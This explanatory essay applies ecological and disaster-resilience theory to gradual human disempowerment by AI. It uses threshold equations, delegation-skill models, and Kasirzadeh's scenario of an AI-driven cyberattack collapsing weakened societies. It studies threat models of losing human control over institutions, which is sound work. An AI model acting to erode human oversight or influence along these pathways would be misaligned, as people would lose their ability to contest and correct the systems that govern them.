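# Can ecological and disaster resilience theory detect and counter gradual disempowerment by AI?

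## What is gradual disempowerment, and what does resilience mean?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over large social systems, such as economies, states and cultures, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Human influence means people's ability to steer, contest and reverse what their institutions do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) to distinguish this process from the sudden AI takeovers that most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk described.

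Resilience generally means a system's capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. Ecologists gave the word a technical meaning in the 1970s while studying lakes, forests and fisheries, and disaster researchers apply it to communities that face earthquakes, floods and droughts. Both groups know of systems that weakened for years without obvious signs and then failed. Human influence might erode in a similar way, through many small, individually sensible decisions to hand work to AI. Whether the tools of ecology and disaster research would help depends on how closely the two kinds of decline match.

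### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions have also depended on people to function, which kept them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody voted. For example, a ruler who ruined the peasantry lost tax revenue, and a factory where nobody would work produced nothing.

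AI can remove institutions' dependence on people. Once a machine does a job better or more cheaply than a person, the institution no longer needs that person's labour, and in time it may not need their taxes, consent or attention either. Explicit control through votes, strikes and boycotts then weakens too, because its effectiveness depends partly on what people can withhold. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who keep humans in place to lose out eventually to those who replace them.

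In the economy, disempowerment would happen through falling wages. Most people earn their income by working, and their spending steers production towards things that people want. If AI takes over most labour, wages shrink as a share of income, household spending shrinks with them, and the owners of AI and other automated firms become firms' best customers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than before while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

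Rentier states, which live on oil or mineral revenue, are a partial precedent for how citizens could lose influence over the state. Their governments need little tax from citizens and have often given them little say. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position, and it could also do without many of the clerks, police officers and soldiers whose cooperation earlier governments needed. The precedent is only suggestive, because Norway had built a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

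Songs, customs, ideologies and other parts of culture have lasted only as long as people remembered them and passed them on, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to lose the people who could spread them. This limit on harmful ideas was always weak, as the history of destructive ideologies shows, but AI systems could remove it altogether by producing, selecting and transmitting ideas among themselves.

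One objection is that technology has displaced workers many times and living standards usually rose afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues reply that human participation stayed necessary through all those disruptions, whereas AI may offer a more competitive alternative in almost every social function, including companionship. The disagreement is therefore about how widely AI can replace people. Society would still depend partly on people if a large class of work stayed beyond AI's abilities, or if people insisted on human judges and representatives regardless of the drawbacks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence declines. A long technical stall, or a political reaction strong enough to reverse automation, would interrupt that process.

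But the process could start before AI can replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams outperformed people working alone, and the AI's contribution pulled the teams' output away from the values that people alone would have expressed, important work would drift away from human values while humans still held the jobs.

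Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice gradual disempowerment and stop it, partly because losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another. They call for research into thresholds and early-warning indicators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, though they might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. A low score at one moment therefore doesn't show whether a society would recover, which is what resilience theory studies.

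### Resilience in ecology

The ecological theory goes back to *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a review by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling (1973). Holling objected that other ecologists studied populations mostly near equilibrium, where the mathematics is easiest. That approach gives little help in predicting whether a fish stock will survive, which depends on which starting conditions lead back to a healthy stock and which lead to extinction. A basin of attraction is the set of all starting conditions from which a system settles into the same long-run state. The usual picture is a ball in a landscape of hollows, which rolls back after a small push but comes to rest somewhere else if pushed over the rim.

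Holling's main example of a system that fluctuates and persists was the spruce budworm, an insect whose larvae strip the needles from fir and spruce. It had broken out six times in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s, and between outbreaks it was very rare. Predators and parasites kept it rare while the forest was young. As the stands aged, balsam fir, which suffers most from the insect, came to dominate and crowded the spruce and birch. An outbreak required both mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. The budworm then multiplied beyond what its predators and parasites could control. The outbreak killed the mature fir, and without that food the budworm's numbers fell until the predators and parasites regained control.

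The forest lasted because of the budworm outbreaks, even though a graph of budworm numbers would suggest a system in constant trouble. Without the outbreaks, fir would have driven out spruce and birch, which the insect damages less or not at all. Fir grew back densely after each outbreak and fed later generations of budworm. Holling therefore distinguished two properties that ecologists had treated as one. He used "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium quickly and with little fluctuation after a temporary disturbance, and "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the populations. By these definitions, the budworm forest is highly resilient despite having little stability.

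The lake trout of Lake Michigan showed the opposite combination. From 1898 to 1940 the catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year. It rose noticeably for four years, then the population collapsed and was nearly extinct by the 1950s. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a predatory fish that had spread through the lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal, although lampreys were still few at the time. Holling thought the fishery had already used up the trout's resilience during the decades of good catches, and that without the lamprey some other surprise would have caused the collapse. He acknowledged that few cases had good long-term records, that his choice of examples was inevitably somewhat biased, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

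Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two kinds of resilience the names that later writers use. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its previous state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to a different regime, meaning a different way of organising itself and functioning.

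A small equation shows how the two can come apart. Let x be the size of a population as a fraction of what its habitat can support, and suppose that below some fraction a the animals are too sparse to find mates. A standard equation for such a population is

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x) · (x − a), with 0 < a < 1,

where r sets the pace of change. A population between a and 1 grows back towards 1, and a population below a dies out. Close to full size, a small loss shrinks over time as e^(−r(1−a)t), so the engineering resilience is the rate r(1 − a). The ecological resilience is the size of the sudden loss that would carry the population to the threshold, which is 1 − a. With r = 1 and a = 0.2, the return rate is 0.8 and the population survives any loss smaller than 80 per cent. With r = 4 and a = 0.7, the return rate is higher, at 1.2, but a loss of more than 30 per cent is fatal. Someone who timed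 recoveries from small losses would rate the more fragile population as the healthier one. If r stays the same while a rises, however, both measures fall together, and slower recovery does then reveal a shrinking margin.

Holling worried that managers gain steadiness at the expense of ecological resilience. In east and south Africa, wild herds once grazed the semiarid grasslands in intense bursts, which periodically favored deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses over more productive grasses that droughts kill. Ranchers replaced this pattern with constant, moderate grazing by cattle. The land became more productive for a while, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and a drought that the grassland would once have survived could now turn it into shrubland. Similarly, Canadian foresters sprayed the budworm with insecticide in the 1950s and 1960s. Spraying saved the trees in the short term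 and encouraged the pulp industry to build more mills, but it left the forest more uniform and vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before.

The organisations in these cases changed along with the ecosystems. Holling found that management agencies became more short-sighted as they pursued efficiency, industries became more dependent on the controlled resource, and the public lost trust. This may be the most suggestive part of his theory for AI. Delegation, meaning handing a task or decision to an AI system, could help an office correct small errors faster while it loses the staff who would know what to do in a large failure. This is a hypothesis, and evidence about grass and fir trees cannot confirm that it holds for offices.

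Holling also recognized that close control can work. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature within a narrow band, not far below the lethal limit. He collected physiological data and found that the range of internal temperatures an animal can survive narrows as regulation tightens, from about 40 degrees Celsius in cold-blooded land animals to about 20 in warm-blooded ones. Warm-blooded animals have still flourished. Five overlapping mechanisms regulate their temperature, none of them especially efficient, and a constant temperature lets them live in places that cold-blooded animals cannot. Holling objected to rigid control of a single quantity by an agency that had lost touch with everything around it.

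### The vocabulary of disaster research

Disaster researchers start from harm to people. In 2016, a United Nations expert group recommended defining a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. The severity of the resulting disaster also depends on exposure (who and what is in the way), vulnerability and capacity. An earthquake that cracks plaster in a city of reinforced buildings can kill thousands in a city of unreinforced brick. *Vulnerability* (2017), from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard. These conditions exist before the hazard arrives, so people can look for them in advance.

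Capacity covers several abilities, which differ mainly in how much change they involve and how long they take. Coping capacity is the ability to absorb, respond to and recover from a shock in the short term. A farming village that gets through a failed harvest on stored grain is coping. According to the United Nations group, this ability needs continuing awareness, resources and good management even in normal times, so a community can lose it during quiet years. Adaptive capacity is the ability to plan for and adjust to risks over the medium and long term, as when the village digs wells or plants hardier crops. The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, also includes the ability to take advantage of opportunities, which matters for AI because people adopt it for its usefulness.

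Transformative capacity is the ability to replace a failing arrangement with a different one. The village might give up farming and live from something else. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines a closely related term, "transformational adaptation", as adaptation that changes the fundamental attributes of a social and ecological system. The glossary also distinguishes soft limits to adaptation, where options may exist but are currently unavailable, from hard limits, where no adaptive action can avoid an intolerable risk. A community near a hard limit gains little from further adjusting its present way of life.

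The official definition of resilience in this field combines both of Holling's meanings. According to the United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030*, a resilient society can resist and absorb the effects of a hazard, which is close to ecological resilience, and recover from them "in a timely and efficient manner", which is close to engineering resilience. The definition also includes preserving and restoring essential structures and functions, which makes sense for a water supply after a flood but fits less well where the old structure caused the problem.

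Most emergency planning is designed for sudden disasters, such as earthquakes, flash floods and chemical explosions, which have a clear time and place and are obvious when they happen. Slow-onset disasters, such as drought, desertification and sea-level rise, emerge gradually. UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* reports that authorities often ignore them until they have become emergencies, some of them irreversible, even though they ought to be easier to manage because they leave time to prepare. Jiménez Alonso, in *Slow onset disasters*, points to a lack of perceived urgency and to gaps in policy. National emergency plans usually govern the response to a flood or a hurricane, while a slow disaster may not be covered by any plan.

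The Somali drought crisis of 2011 shows how little a forecast can achieve alone. Early-warning systems predicted it 11 months ahead, according to *Understanding slow and rapid onset disasters*, but by September 2012 nearly a million people had fled to camps in Kenya and Ethiopia. Earlier droughts had already made the region more vulnerable. A slow hazard can thus leave people more vulnerable to its next episode, and delegating work to AI could do the same if each round left fewer people able to take the work back.

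Slow disasters are also hard to count. UNDRR's *Fast forwarding disaster tracking system to slow-onset events* points out that desertification has no clear start or end date, which makes it hard to record in a database of events. Mainstream disaster research has often left out famine, according to *Challenges Associated with Creeping Disasters in Disaster Risk Science and Practice* (Staupe-Delgado and Rubin, 2022), which draws on famine scholarship to rethink how disasters begin. Gradual disempowerment, if it occurs, would belong with these cases. It would have no date of onset, and much of what caused it would look at the time like ordinary improvement in services.

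### Translating the terms

The table pairs terms from both fields with the AI case. A state variable is the quantity whose condition we are assessing, a driver is a slowly changing pressure on it, and a disturbance is a shorter shock.

| Concept | Example from ecology or disaster research | Counterpart in the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| State variable | Number of trout in a lake | Human influence over an institution or a larger system |
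| Driver | Decades of heavy fishing | A rising delegation level, the share of tasks and decisions handed to AI |
| Disturbance | Arrival of the sea lamprey | A long outage, a faulty model update or a budget crisis that forces rapid staff cuts |
| Regime | Abundant trout, or hardly any | Institutions that depend on people and answer to them, or institutions that run without them |
| Vulnerability | Harm left behind by earlier droughts | Lost skills, or reliance on a single AI supplier |
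| Coping capacity | Stored grain | Staff who can do the work by hand while a system is down |
| Adaptive capacity | Wells and hardier crops | Retraining, and revised rules on what to delegate |
| Transformative capacity | A new livelihood | A new basis for public revenue or representation once wages and labour no longer provide one |

Some of these pairings are looser than others. A biologist can count fishing pressure and trout numbers separately, but the delegation level and human influence are harder to separate, because people who have lost influence over an institution have also lost some of their say over how much it delegates. The delegation level can then behave as a second state variable instead of an outside pressure. The two regimes in the table are also an assumption, since nobody has shown that institutions fall into two states with a boundary between them rather than spreading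 evenly along a scale.

Anyone applying the theory also has to specify what should be resilient, to what, and for whom. *Modeling social resilience* (Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows why the first of these matters. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed much of the Internet hardware in lower Manhattan and knocked out an exchange point that had carried 70 per cent of transatlantic traffic. Global routing was working normally again within a few hours, so the flow of data was resilient even though the hardware was not. Similarly, a tax office that runs on AI might keep collecting revenue through a recession and a flood while citizens lose influence over it because they no longer have any practical way to dispute an assessment.

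Whether a system is resilient depends on the threat. Schweitzer and colleagues note that a system may withstand an earthquake but succumb to the spread of a disease, and they expect no universal concept of resilience to emerge. Similarly, an agency might easily handle a week without its AI supplier but be helpless after ten years of training no new staff. Schweitzer and colleagues also consider modern society far too complex for a formal model, and they limit their work to teams and other small organisations. A claim about the resilience of one hospital or ministry is therefore easier to test than a claim about humanity.

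The "for whom" part is the easiest to miss when using a single number. The 0-to-1 agency measure in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. If AI let a minister and a few company directors steer a country more closely than before while everyone else lost their say, a measure of total human influence might hardly change.

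## Is the loss of human influence a sudden shift or a steady decline?

Human influence could shrink in proportion to the work that people hand over, or it could hold up for years and then collapse. In ecology, a regime shift is an abrupt, lasting change in how a system is organised and functions. A critical transition is a regime shift in which a small change in a driver removes the current stable state. It has a threshold that people might locate and avoid, and the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears that threshold, which may give a warning. Once the transition has happened, though, restoring the earlier conditions isn't enough to undo it. A steady decline has no threshold and gives no such warning, and because each step does only a little damage, no step stands out as the one to refuse.

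The word "gradual" doesn't rule out a sudden shift. As *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out, it means gradual compared with the standard takeover scenarios, so a loss of influence that took ten years would qualify and could still include a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into thresholds, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends that call to armed forces, where small reductions in human control might escape notice until people had already ceded authority.

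### A model with a threshold

A standard minimal example of a critical transition is the equation

dx/dt = r + x − x³,

where x is the state of the system and r is now the driver (in the earlier population equation, r set the pace of growth). For AI, x could stand for human influence over an institution, measured from a midpoint, so that a negative value means weak influence. The driver r could stand for whatever favours human participation, so it falls as the delegation level rises. The term x is a positive feedback, meaning one that amplifies change: people who have influence can use it to keep their influence, and people who have lost some find it harder to prevent further losses. The term −x³ is a negative feedback, which dampens change and keeps x within bounds.

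The system is at rest when r + x − x³ = 0. With r = 0, the solutions are x = 1, 0 and −1. The upper and lower states are stable, and the middle one is the boundary between their basins of attraction. As r falls, the upper state and the boundary move closer together. When r = 0, a sudden loss must be just over 1 to push the system across the boundary. At r = −0.3, the upper state is at about 0.79 and the boundary at about 0.34, so a loss of just over 0.45 is enough.

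The upper state and the unstable middle state meet where the slope of x³ − x is zero. There, 3x² = 1, so x ≈ 0.577 and r = x³ − x ≈ −0.385. If r falls below that value, the upper state disappears and x drops to the lower state, near −1.15. The equation is symmetrical, so the lower state disappears only when r rises above about +0.385. Between these two values of r, the system's state depends on its history, as the table shows for slow changes in r.

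| Driver r | Resting state as r falls from a high value | Resting state as r rises from a low value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | −0.79 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | −1.13 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

Because of this property, called hysteresis, undoing a change requires reversing its cause well past the point where the change occurred. An institution that lost its human influence at r = −0.4 would not regain it at −0.3, or even at 0.

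For comparison, the equation dx/dt = r − x describes a steady decline. Its resting state is x = r, so lowering r by 0.1 lowers x by 0.1, and raising r again restores x. Small disturbances always fade at the same rate, so recovery times would not show how far the decline had gone.

The strength of the positive feedback determines which of the two equations fits better. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (Klose, Karle and colleagues, 2019) uses the cubic equation with adjustable coefficients, replacing x − x³ with ax − bx³. The thresholds then lie at ±2√((a/3)³/b), which is ±0.385 when a and b are both 1. If a falls to a quarter of its value, the range of r with two stable states becomes eight times narrower. If a is zero or negative, because damping forces outweigh amplifying ones, there is only one stable state and no threshold. Much of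 the dispute about gradual disempowerment is in effect about the size and sign of a.

A critical transition can also be slow. Suppose r drops from 0 to −0.4, just past the threshold. The state x then takes about 17 units of time to fall from 1 to 0, with most of that time spent between 0.7 and 0.4, and less than two units to fall from 0 to −1. An observer of the long first phase would probably report a steady decline. If r returned to 0 during that phase, x would recover completely. Something similar may be true of coral reefs. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026), a reef already shifting to a different state may decline slowly enough for quick action to rescue it.

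### Does the AI case meet the criteria?

Ecologists rarely know the equation that governs a lake, so they look for evidence of a critical transition in its records. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, use five criteria:

1. The state of the system shifts abruptly.
2. Positive feedback drives the shift.
3. The driver changes in small increments.
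4. The observed states cluster around two or more values, which suggests multiple stable states.
5. The system shows hysteresis.

Other kinds of regime shift meet some of these criteria. A sudden jump in the driver can cause a sudden jump in the state, which satisfies only the first and fourth. A steep but continuous response to a slowly changing driver satisfies everything except hysteresis. O'Brien and colleagues examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes and classified changes as critical transitions in only four of the 18 cases. They add that observations cannot confirm the mechanism without experiments or modelling. Lakes are the textbook example of critical transitions, so these results are a reason not to assume that institutions undergo them.

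The incremental driver is the easiest criterion to accept for AI. Organisations often delegate one task at a time, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity losing control through local, often rational delegations that accumulate and compound. But delegation can also happen in large steps, as when a government moves a whole department to a new system under one contract. The speed of delegation may matter too. Hastings and colleagues describe rate-induced tipping, in which a system withstands a slow change but shifts to another regime if the same change is fast. An agency might have time to retrain its staff if delegation took twenty years, but not if it took two.

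There is no comparable evidence for abrupt shifts or multiple stable states, and an abrupt loss of human influence to AI is still a prediction. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of delegation with two stable outcomes, in which people's starting point determines whether they end up capable or dependent. However, a model can have two stable states even if real institutions do not.

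Society as a whole may have no single threshold either. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that a tipping "point" implies one driver and one state variable, whereas real systems have several of each. If a thousand public agencies each lost human influence abruptly, but at different levels of delegation, the national total would decline smoothly. An official who watched only the total would see a steady decline and miss the thresholds in individual agencies.

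The arguments for hysteresis are better, though no measurements support it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution would choose to do it. Where the threshold lies would depend on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated and which parts of them have lost capacity. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, so expertise could start to shrink before automation arrives.

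Testing for hysteresis in institutions would require cases in which delegation fell after rising, just as O'Brien and colleagues could identify it in lakes only where the environmental pressure had at some point eased. A loss of influence can also be permanent without hysteresis. In the steady-decline equation, x stays low for as long as r does, and competition could keep r low indefinitely. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment.

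### How losses could reinforce one another

Writers on AI have argued most fully for positive feedback. Kulveit and colleagues say it arises from the links between the economy, the state and culture. These links can let each system correct the others, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but they also transmit harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its economic power for decades to shape government policy and cultural attitudes. AI companies could similarly use their revenue to lobby for looser rules and win public approval, which would bring them more revenue.

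Attempts to use one system to repair another can backfire. If AI took most jobs, a government could support everyone from taxes on AI profits, but citizens would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would reduce that danger but make policy more vulnerable to harmful shifts in culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such remedies move the burden onto another system that is also under pressure.

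Klose and colleagues link two systems, each governed by the cubic equation, by adding a term d·x₁ to the second system's equation so that it depends on the state of the first. With d = 0.2 and the first system near its upper state of 1, the second keeps its upper state until r₂ falls below about −0.585. If the first system has collapsed to about −1, the second loses its upper state at −0.185. The link therefore protects the second system while the first is healthy and endangers it after the first collapses, a formal parallel to the similar argument Kulveit and colleagues make about states and economies.

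The size of this effect depends on d. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of d but don't estimate it. Hastings and colleagues note that one subsystem's collapse may not start a cascade if its links to the others are weak.

Several systems can also fail at about the same time because they share a cause. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies, governments and individuals each to have their own reasons to adopt AI, regardless of what the others do. In the Arab Spring of 2010–2011, protests spread from country to country, sometimes skipping one, but Hastings and colleagues report that rising food prices may have triggered them separately in countries with weak ties to the rest. Whether failures spread or share a cause matters for policy, because restrictions on lobbying by AI companies would weaken a link between the economy and the state but would not change the shared incentive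 to automate.

### The accumulation of small disruptions

Collapse can also result from slow erosion followed by a shock. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a very powerful AI causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

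Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices let attackers reach essential infrastructure, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments absorbed by crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She argues that the earlier damage turns a severe blackout into an irreversible catastrophe.

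In the cubic equation, this corresponds to a sudden drop in x when r has already fallen to about −0.3. The upper state still exists, but a drop of 0.45 is enough to push x out of its basin. Society could therefore collapse without the driver reaching the critical value, and anyone watching only for that value would miss the danger.

The hypothesis is not yet a testable model. Kasirzadeh considers critical thresholds essential but leaves others to set them. She also doesn't specify which signals would show that negative feedback could no longer contain the damage. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse, because most of the affected economies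 and services recovered.

Another difference is that essential systems stop working in her scenario, while in that of Kulveit and colleagues, factories and ministries may work better than ever as people lose their say over them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the two under "gradual loss of control" and defines that category by a critical event that triggers a catastrophe. Yet its main pathway runs from widespread AI use to lost jobs and unaffordable necessities, with no separate shock. Keeping the two scenarios apart is useful because the evidence for them differs. For example, proof that power grids were fragile would be little help in judging whether citizens could still change a government policy.

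### The declining ability to respond

Both scenarios raise the question of why people would not intervene as things got worse. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* offers the general answer that some threats damage the capacities needed to fight them. An organised-crime group, for example, can take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, and each success makes the next one easier. HIV similarly damages the immune system, which would otherwise fight it.

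The essay divides the capacity to respond into three parts. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, implementation capacity is the ability to carry out the solution, and coordination capacity is the ability to act together. Delegation to AI could weaken all three. For example, a ministry might rely on AI to judge whether its AI was working well, have no staff who could take over, and answer to a public too divided to agree on a change.

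At some point an actor's remaining capacity falls below what is needed to contain the threat. According to *Disempowerment spirals*, this threshold usually comes well before the actor is powerless, and it can rarely be located exactly in practice. For example, a company may become unable to repair its culture after losing key employees, even though most of its staff are still there.

The essay's critical threshold is a different kind of threshold from the critical value of r. Rocha and colleagues distinguish a tipping point, the value of a driver at which a system's long-run behaviour changes, from a threshold, the boundary between two basins of attraction. The essay's threshold resembles the boundary. An institution could cross it through a series of losses while its delegation level stayed the same.

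Help from outside can sometimes end a spiral. A national government can send investigators to a corrupt city, and doctors can treat an HIV infection. A hospital or agency that had lost its expertise could likewise hire from others that had kept theirs, but humanity as a whole would have no outside help. The essay applies this idea to existential risk only tentatively, however, and acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most such risks take this form. It relies partly on the observation that gradual stories of disempowerment are easier to construct than abrupt ones, which is weak evidence about how events would unfold.

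An organisation often cannot tell whether it still has a capacity without trying to use it. A benefits office may employ staff to process claims by hand if the AI fails. If they haven't done so for five years, the staff list shows that the posts exist, but not whether the work would get done. The office might discover the loss only during an outage, when it had already passed the point where it could recover without help. Delegation can also feel like a gain in power, since one short instruction now produces a complete report, and people who feel more capable have little reason to check what they have lost.

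### Would people resist?

Visible harm often provokes a forceful response, as the changes to airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 show. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, focuses on resistance in his critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as the main cause of social change and people as onlookers. In his reading, their accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out forces that would slow, redirect or reverse the process.

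Jedlička identifies several such forces. People act on their beliefs about events, and this can make the beliefs come true, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. A belief that AI is about to take over could instead lead people to prevent the takeover. Those who lose jobs or autonomy may organise, and many of them will be skilled professionals, better placed to do so than earlier displaced workers. Others will depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it. He expects the outcome to vary between regions, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions.

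He calls the resulting discontinuity a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, often imagined as runaway self-improvement. A social singularity would occur when people's anticipation of that threshold became strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. The abrupt change would start with society's reaction and could either increase or reduce human influence.

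The critique identifies a real weakness, which ecological theory shares. Rocha and colleagues observe that research on regime shifts pays less attention to human agency than research on deliberate social transformation does. Unlike trout facing lampreys, people can campaign against automation. In the cubic equation, effective resistance would lower the coefficient a and might remove the threshold altogether.

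Both accounts include some resistance, so the claim that they contain only positive feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but argue that both would become less effective as states automated their police and armies and learned to predict unrest. They also expect companies to have stronger reasons to evade regulation the more profit it costs them. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but the government responds with more of it. So the disagreement is mainly about how strong resistance would be, and for how long.

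Jedlička's historical examples don't settle whether human influence would be lost suddenly or steadily. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, show that people resist technologies that threaten their livelihoods, but he acknowledges that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, had leverage because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of leverage will disappear.

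The outcome could therefore depend on when people resist. In a rough model, human influence x runs from 0 to 1, grievance is proportional to 1 − x, and people's leverage is proportional to x. If the force of resistance is proportional to the product of grievance and leverage, x(1 − x), it peaks when people have lost half their influence. Resistance would then act as a negative feedback during the first half of the decline, as Jedlička expects, and fade during the second half, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Real grievance and leverage may not follow these formulas, but the example shows how both sides could be right about different stages.

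Regional differences are similarly ambiguous. They count against the uniform, worldwide decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a country that kept people in charge would preserve skills that others had lost. But Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate that countries which hold back could fall behind economically, so that the most powerful states would be those whose citizens have the least power. Another of Jedlička's mechanisms, lock-in, supports the accounts he criticises. Early choices about technology become hard to reverse once organisations have built their routines around them, which is one way delegation could produce hysteresis.

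Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also concedes that past societies' success in correcting course may reflect survivorship bias, and that AI that outthinks people could be harder to correct than any earlier technology. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupted without warning. During that time, his theory and the gradual scenarios would predict much the same observations, so a quiet decade would not show which was right.

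## What do mathematical models of delegation predict?

The cubic equation has a threshold because it assumes a strong positive feedback. Two models from 2026 derive a similar feedback from how people learn and forget. In both, a person's skill and level of delegation affect each other. People lose skills they stop using, and those who perform worse than the AI delegate more work to it. Both models have two stable outcomes. In one, people stay skilled and delegate little, and in the other they delegate nearly everything.

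These models describe skill, which is only one part of human influence. But people who can no longer do a task will find it harder to check an AI's work, dispute it or take the task back.

### How practice and delegation interact

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, consider someone who faces a long series of similar tasks, does some alone, hands the rest to AI and gets feedback on the results. The person's skill θ (theta) runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance without AI. The delegation level is p, and the AI's skill on the same scale is θₐ. The average error on a task is (1 − skill)², so a person with skill 0.4 has an error of 0.36, and an AI with skill 0.8 has an error of 0.04. Skill and delegation change as follows:

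dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice, which is greatest when people do most tasks themselves and still have much to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which increases with delegation and with the person's current skill. Its strength is set by Δ (delta). In the second equation, the square brackets contain the person's error minus the AI's error, so delegation rises when the AI does better and falls when the person does better, at a speed set by κ (kappa). The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

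Suppose an employer fixes delegation at 30 per cent. Only the first equation then matters, and skill stops changing when learning balances forgetting:

(1 − p)(1 − θ) = Δpθ, so θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp).

At 30 per cent delegation (p = 0.3) and with Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.54. A novice improves to that level and an expert declines to it. At 50 per cent delegation, skill settles at 0.33, and it recovers to 0.54 if delegation returns to 30 per cent. When the delegation rate is fixed, the level at which skill settles therefore falls steadily as that rate rises, without a threshold or hysteresis.

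The result changes when people adjust delegation to performance. Someone less skilled than the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, until they have no skill and delegate everything. Someone who starts out more skilled than the AI delegates less, practises more and pulls further ahead, until they reach full skill and delegate nothing.

Between these outcomes lies a saddle point, a resting state that the system approaches from some directions and leaves in others. Delegation stops changing when θ = θₐ, because the person and the AI then perform equally well. Putting θ = θₐ into the balance between learning and forgetting gives the delegation level at the saddle:

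p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

With Δ = 2, this is 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 for an AI with skill 0.5, and 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11 for an AI with skill 0.8. The boundary between the two basins of attraction runs through the saddle and slopes upwards, so less skilled people can delegate less before they cross it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that there is exactly one such boundary and that better AI lowers it at every skill level.

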